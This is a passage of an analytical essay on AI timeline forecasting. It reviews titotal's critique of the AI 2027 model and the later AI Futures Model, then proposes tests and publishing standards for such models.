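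If these arguments are right, the curve has to bend upwards at some point, but the forecast also assumed that the bend had already begun at a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland's intuition is that the bend becomes substantial somewhere between horizons of weeks and months. When he estimated the difficulty of different doublings without looking at what the answers implied, he got a shortening of about 7 percent per doubling between hours and weeks, and about 30 percent between weeks and years. He concluded that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones, but found no better formula that was similarly simple.

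The data could not settle the matter, because METR's series then had only 11 points and titotal fitted them about equally well with a shortening curve and another accelerating curve. By 2030 the shortening curve gave an infinite horizon, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. A further comparison of six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, gave dates for a superhuman coder from 2026 to never. The AI Futures Project liked and agreed with this comparison.

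### Where the text, the code and the graph differed

Step 5 contained a bug. Lifland estimated that AI sped up research by a factor of about 1.1 in 2025 and would speed it up by a factor of 8.5 once superhuman coders existed. The code raised the speed-up from the first figure to the second in equal percentage steps, so it was about 3.1 at the halfway point.

titotal found the problem by running the calculation backwards. With Jurkovic's parameters, it gave a speed-up of about 0.6 for 2022, as if AI had been slowing research down. Jurkovic himself had estimated that AI tools made progress 3 to 30 percent faster between 2022 and 2024. Lifland had meant to apply the percentage steps only to the gain above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. The halfway speed-up should therefore have been 1.87.

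Correcting this bug alone moved the median date back by nine months. It also brought the accelerating simulations much closer to past time horizons, although the AI Futures Project admits that this was partly luck, because it had not checked the fit to the past before publishing. Checking the speed-up needed no new data, because the forecasters already had opinions about its value in 2022, even though nobody knew what it would be in 2026.

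A robustness check is worth little if every value it tries leads to the same kind of answer. The forecasters' second method, which they preferred, used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR. To predict when AI would reach a score of 1.5, their estimate for the best human, they fitted a curve that levels off and assumed a ceiling of 2.0. They reported that changing this ceiling to 1.75 or 2.25 made little difference. titotal replied that both values are above 1.5, so AI was bound to reach the target. It would never do so with a ceiling of 1.4.

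The simulation did not use the fitted curve, but a range of dates that each forecaster entered by hand. The fit gave a range of early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland entered September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first called this a falsehood, but withdrew the word because a table in the appendix listed the forecasters' dates. The AI Futures Project says that the text described their estimates as adjustments to the fit, and it has since made this clearer.

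A popular graph also showed recent AI systems close to an accelerating curve. According to its caption, each doubling was 15 percent easier than the last, but the model used 10 percent. The curve came from a separate, simplified calculation whose code had its own bug. Meanwhile, Scott Alexander, another of the scenario's authors, presented the curve as a prediction of *AI 2027* and cited newly measured AI systems as support for it.

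The AI Futures Project apologised. It added that the model's central path rose more slowly through 2025 than the curve on the graph, so the new systems would have looked like even stronger evidence for early dates if compared with that path. That seems correct, but comparing them with the graph did not test the model.

### The case for publishing the least bad model

Fixing all the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The median wait after publication almost doubled, from 28 months to 55. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to 30. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500 and called revisions of this size normal in a young field.

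It rejected the conclusion that the model was bad and still considers the original one of the best available. It mainly argues that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI will change the value of a degree, and refusing to estimate when often means assuming that the change is far away. A published model also shows readers where an estimate comes from and gives critics something to correct.

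titotal accepts rough models as an intellectual exercise but objects to people basing life decisions on them. The critique recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and avoiding actions that would end badly if the forecast were wrong. The AI Futures Project agrees, but replies that the advice is hard to apply without probabilities. A person who thinks AGI is equally likely in each of the next thousand years should plan differently from one who gives some weight to the short timelines common at AI companies.

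Outside reactions to the critique were mixed. *The practical value of flawed models*, written by someone who had experimented with the code, called the technical analysis excellent but titotal too confident about the philosophical conclusions. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thezvi wrote that publishing a wrong answer at length is how one gets criticism this good.

The project's defence is a convincing reason to publish the model but a weaker reason to rely on its date, because the best available model may still not be good enough for a particular decision. It may have been good enough for someone starting a three-year law degree in 2025. Both 55 percent and 30 percent are high enough to take into account, so the bugs might not have changed that person's decision. An employer deciding whether to stop hiring programmers in 2027 or in 2029 would have been badly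 misled.

METR's simpler constant-doubling trend has only two parameters, and titotal thinks 11 data points cannot support a model with six or nine. The AI Futures Project answers that if it left out an important factor, it would have to adjust for that factor by intuition, which is less transparent. This is reasonable as long as readers know which numbers are intuitive. The original forecast did not make this prominent, but it now carries a notice that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

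Readers could also have noticed how far the forecasters disagreed. Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* gives a median of 2033 for FutureSearch, the forecasting company that co-wrote the appendix, compared with 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced the model at the end of 2025 with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding, and the model still estimates when this happens largely from METR's time horizons. In the second, AI acquires what the project calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Once AI matches the best human researcher at this, it can do all AI research, and the third stage models how quickly it then improves itself.

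With median parameters, the old model's accelerating version gave a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model gives December 2031. The project attributes the five years to these changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
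| Computing power for experiments now counts as an input | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. The project writes that improving the model changed its views more than new evidence did. For example, it had not realised that its old model assumed software research never gets harder, which amounts to setting β to 0 in the Jones equation.

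The project's view of what happens after full automation changed even more. In its central case, AI's self-improvement without more chips used to accelerate, and now it slows down. In the old model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 70 percent as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before if better research taste is the only thing driving progress. The doublings still get shorter in 38 percent of simulations.

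The AI Futures Project now acknowledges that it has data for only some of its model's parameters and guesses the others. Visitors to its website can change the parameters. Kokotajlo reports that replacing the accelerating curve with a constant doubling time delays his forecast date for automated coding by five years, to 2034. The accelerating curve, the assumption titotal criticised most, therefore still has a large effect on the date.

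Lifland also adjusted the model's output by hand, moving his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. His 80 percent range runs from 2027 to 2085. Thompson and Smith recommend this kind of judgement, and there is some reason to take Lifland's seriously, because he made a similar adjustment to the old model's output and the new model's output has moved in the same direction.

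In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates and said that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident. It seems to have made a larger change since. A list of its posts includes one from 10 November 2026 titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If the title reflects its current estimate, anyone planning around the project's central date would have had to change plans twice in nineteen months.

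### Five tests

A reader doesn't need to be a physicist to find weaknesses like these. Five questions go a long way.

**Does the conclusion follow from one assumption that can be stated in plain words?** The shortening curve predicts infinite time horizons in 45 months because it assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before. Anyone who doubts that doublings shorten by a tenth has no reason to believe the 45 months, and the equation adds only arithmetic. The race model adds more than that. "Careless teams win because they are faster" explains why safety might lose, but the model is needed to show that the dilemma lies between disaster probabilities of 0.33 and 0.78. A conclusion that follows from one assumption may still be true, but people should then argue about the assumption.

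**Could the model have given the opposite answer?** *GATE* could not have produced the opposite answer on whether AI will automate all work, because every run ends with full automation. The AI Futures Model could have produced either answer on whether self-improvement speeds up, because it does in some simulations and not in others. A reader can apply the same test to a robustness check, as the RE-Bench ceiling shows.

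**Do absurd inputs change the output?** Suppose nine tenths of the researchers in the 17-month example of the Jones equation are dismissed. With a λ of 1.40, progress falls to about a twenty-fifth of its former pace, so each remaining researcher becomes only 40 percent as productive as before. They should become more productive, because they duplicate less of each other's work. The λ is therefore unrealistic, which is much harder to notice from the 17-month figure alone.

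Changing some inputs should not affect the output. Multiplying the starting value of *A* by a thousand leaves the 17 months unchanged, as it should, because software quality has no natural unit. It is therefore best to decide how the output should respond before running the test. The nanosecond dispute arose because the two sides disagreed about how it should respond.

**Is the precision justified?** In Gan's main example of a pause agreed between two countries, the agreement lasts until month 18.9, which implies that the date is known to within a few days. The decimal helps someone check Gan's solution, but a government should ignore it, because halving the assumed cost of monitoring extends the agreement by more than a year and doubling that cost rules out a lasting agreement.

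One test of a working formalism is whether a stranger can rerun it. *AI 2027* passes, to its credit, and outsiders found its bugs only because the code was public. But public code isn't enough. *The practical value of flawed models* ran the code and distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero, yet missed how strange the curve was. The *AI 2027* appendix contained almost no equations, so titotal had to derive the curve from a one-sentence description. Small models are easier to check. Anyone can recalculate the thresholds in Han and colleagues' race model from the printed payoffs, and can also spot the oddity in how the preprint treats conditionally safe teams.

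### Standards for publishing a model

Other fields have written similar demands into guidelines. Andrea Saltelli and colleagues published a manifesto for modellers in Nature in 2020, prompted by the use of models in the COVID-19 pandemic. They ask modellers to do five things:

- test how uncertainty in all the assumptions affects the result;
- avoid making a model more complicated than the evidence can support;
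- disclose the purposes and values that shaped the model;
- consider the harm that a falsely precise number can do;
- admit what nobody knows.

AI modellers have made most progress on the first and the last. Davidson, Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project all vary many parameters at once, and the AI Futures Project labels its guesses as guesses. They have done less about complexity. The AI Futures Model has more parts than the model titotal called too complicated, and the project has to show that each part improves the forecast. It could do this by publishing a simple trend's forecast next to the model's and comparing their errors every year.

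In 2006, ecologists led by Volker Grimm proposed the ODD (overview, design concepts and details) protocol for describing simulations of many interacting agents. A modeller describes the purpose, the agents and their variables, the order of events, the starting conditions, the data and every rule, in enough detail for somebody else to rebuild the simulation without the original code. The protocol would suit models of races on networks, where the results can depend on whether teams copy each other all at once or one at a time. It would also have exposed the gap between the RE-Bench curve and the simulation, since modellers who follow it must state where every input comes from.

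The easiest standard to state is that a model should make dated predictions. *AI 2027* met this standard, and its authors graded the results. The 17-month example cannot meet it, because the 17 months are counted from the unknown day when AI takes over all AI research. The race models give no dates, but their authors could still predict which companies will shorten their safety tests after losing customers to a rival. Modellers who revise their forecasts should keep the old versions online with dates, so that readers can see what they originally predicted.

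None of this replaces independent checks. Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasters of AGI lack resolved forecasts to learn from, robust benchmarks, continuous information about what AI systems can do, and independent validation of influential models. They want researchers to attack the core assumptions of such models, and forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. They recommend spreading this work across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships so that it does not depend on a single funder or host.

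The dispute over *AI 2027* shows why this matters. The critique came close to what Sarma and colleagues want, but one person wrote it in their spare time, and it covered only one appendix. It appeared two months after the forecast, when almost a million people had already visited the website. It also went smoothly because the forecasters had published their code, answered questions and offered money for corrections, though no forecaster has to do any of this.

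The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues needs extra checking because three language models, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, did the primary drafting. The human researchers directed the work, checked facts, and reviewed and revised the text. The companies that make these language models are among those whose future the report discusses. RAND disclosed the models' role on an opening page, and that role does not make the findings wrong. Readers can trace most of the report's factual claims to their sources. Its claim that nobody has systematically validated the influential mathematical models needs more care, because it depends on how thorough the search was, and a language model can write such a sentence just as fluently after a poor search as after a good one.
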